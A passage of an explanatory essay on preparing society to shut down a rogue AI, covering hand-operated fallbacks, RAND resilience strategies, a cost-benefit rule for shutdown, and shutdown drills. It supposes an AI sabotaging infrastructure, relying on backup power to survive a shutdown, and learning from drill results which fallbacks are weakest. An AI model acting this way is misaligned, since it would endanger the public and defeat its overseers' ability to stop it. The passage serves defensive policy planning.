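Even some critics see an important advantage in protecting the targets. Good defences around a water supply would work against any AI, including one that criminals had stolen or that anyone could download, while making one company's model safe would not protect the supply from other models.

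The critics are probably right that people can't protect everything from a superintelligence, but a fallback may only need to survive until the AI is shut down. If an AI needs a week to sabotage a city's hand-operated pumps, and officials can shut the AI down in two days, the pumps will still work when they do. An AI also can't hack simple equipment such as a handwheel, and would have to send a person or a machine to break it.

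### Resilience as a national strategy

Jackson makes an economic case for preparation that doesn't depend on any risk of takeover. He expects AI accidents to become a normal part of life, and he focuses on harm that countries would survive rather than extinction. He thinks a country that develops advanced AI first could still fall behind one that has fewer or less damaging accidents.

Suppose the leading country gains $100 billion a year from AI and loses $90 billion to accidents. A rival starts five years later, gains as much, and loses 5 per cent less to accidents. The leader keeps $10 billion a year and the rival keeps $14.5 billion, so the rival's total overtakes the leader's about 16 years after the leader started. Jackson uses the same 5 per cent advantage in his illustration. However, the rival would have no advantage if its precautions cost more than $4.5 billion a year, and the argument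 is much weaker if accidents are rare.

Many of his proposals would also make a shutdown less harmful. He wants data centres to be able to stop one customer's AI without stopping everyone else's. This is difficult now because operators can't easily tell which customer's system is causing trouble. He also wants state and local officials to find out whether they have the authority to cut a data centre's power, and to practise with the companies involved. Otherwise, he warns, working out what to shut down could take too long in an emergency. Most of these preparations work no matter who is responsible for an attack. That would have helped the players in RAND's Robot Insurgency exercise, who spent much of their time trying to identify the attacker.

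Jackson describes his proposals as a companion to another RAND strategy, Frelinger and Mueller's *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (2026). Frelinger and Mueller worry about countries racing to build artificial general intelligence because they expect the winner to dominate everyone else. They propose that the United States avoid disaster however the race goes by making its AI industry more resilient and preparing to counter rivals' AI-enabled weapons, rather than by trying to win the race or slow it down. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* similarly proposes mutual restraint, assurance and resilience as an alternative to threats of preventive war.

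A more resilient AI industry might make war less likely, since a country has less reason to attack data centres that would survive. But data centres that can withstand a foreign attack may also be harder for their own government to shut down.

### Whom does a measure help?

A measure makes shutdown easier to justify if it reduces the deaths from a shutdown (C) by a larger factor than it reduces the chance that the shutdown works (q). This follows from the decision rule, in which the required p is C ÷ (q × L). In the invented cases below, 8 billion lives (L) are at stake.

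| Preparation | Deaths from shutdown (C) | Chance that shutdown works (q) | Required p |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 800 million | 100% | 10% |
| Paper procedures, hand tools and food stocks | 8 million | 100% | 0.1% |
| Tougher power grid | 8 million | 50% | 0.2% |
| Independent power for data centres | 800 million | 50% | 20% |

Paper procedures and food stocks help people almost exclusively, because an AI doesn't eat or operate equipment by hand. An AI that depends on human workers would also benefit from food stocks, because they would help those workers survive longer.

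Denkenberger and his co-authors cite an estimate of about $20 billion to protect the American grid from solar storms and electromagnetic pulses, and put the worldwide cost at around $100 billion. This protection could save a great many lives after a solar storm, but it would also keep electricity flowing to a rogue AI and make a pulse even less useful as a last resort against one. In the table it is still a good investment, because the deaths it prevents far outweigh the lost chances to stop the AI.

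Automated repair is more worrying because robots would do one of the main jobs for which an AI still needs people. Robots that fix power lines would also restore electricity sooner after a storm, and utilities could keep some of that benefit while leaving a few essential steps, such as reconnecting a data centre's substation, to human crews.

Solar panels and batteries keep hospital patients alive when the grid is down, but they could also keep a rogue AI running if installed at a data centre. A government could require large data centres with their own power to have a manual disconnect switch that no software can override.

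### Practising a shutdown

A fallback that nobody has tested may turn out like Heathrow's. Some industries practise losing important systems. North American grid rules require operators to test, at least every three years, the power stations that can restart without outside electricity. In 2018, the American defence research agency DARPA ran an exercise on Plum Island, near New York, in which engineers had to restart a small isolated grid while a team of hackers kept attacking it. Netflix regularly redirects its customers away from a whole region of Amazon's data centres to check that its service keeps working, and this practice helped it through a real Amazon failure in September 2015.

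An AI shutdown drill would work in a similar way. A hospital, bank or utility would switch off its AI for an hour, then a night, then a weekend, and measure:

- how long it takes to stop every copy after someone gives the order
- how long the fallback takes to start, compared with the service's endurance time
- how much of the normal service the fallback provides, and how long staff can keep it going
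- what else stops working unexpectedly

Together, these results would give officials a much better estimate of C. Suppose a city believes its crews can supply 80 per cent of its electricity by hand, but they manage only 60 per cent in a drill. The city then knows it would have to ration electricity through a shortage twice as large as it expected, and can train more staff before an emergency. Regular drills would also show whether dependence was growing. If the fallback took 20 minutes to start last year and takes two hours this year, people have probably lost skills or removed old equipment.

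A weekend drill without AI won't reveal a shortage of spare parts that would appear in the third week. During a drill, staff can and should turn the AI back on if a patient is in danger, but they might not have that choice in a real shutdown. If the AI can read the results, it will learn which fallbacks are weakest, so organisations should keep the most sensitive findings on paper.

Most firms have little reason to pay for shutdown drills. A drill disrupts business now, while the emergency it prepares for may never come, and many of the people it would protect are other firms' customers. A bad result could also embarrass the managers who ordered the drill or help someone sue the company.

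Jackson describes a further problem, which researchers noticed after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Firms hesitate to protect themselves if a less careful firm could still bring them down. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike showed how far one firm's mistake can spread. It crashed Windows computers around the world, at a total cost of about $13 billion, and staff had to repair many of them by hand.

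Suppose ten firms depend on one another, and AI failures cost each of them $2 million a year on average unless all ten have working fallbacks. Drills cost each firm $1 million a year and would prevent these losses if everyone took part. But if each of the other nine has a 90 per cent chance of taking part, the chance that all nine do is only 39 per cent. A firm that pays $1 million can then expect to save about $770,000, so none of the firms runs the drills.

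Firms could solve this by agreeing to prepare together, and insurers could charge prepared firms less. Regulators can also require preparation. Since January 2025, the European Union has made banks test their backup systems and plan how they would leave important technology suppliers. A similar rule for AI could make all ten firms hold drills, and each would then save $2 million a year for the $1 million it spent.
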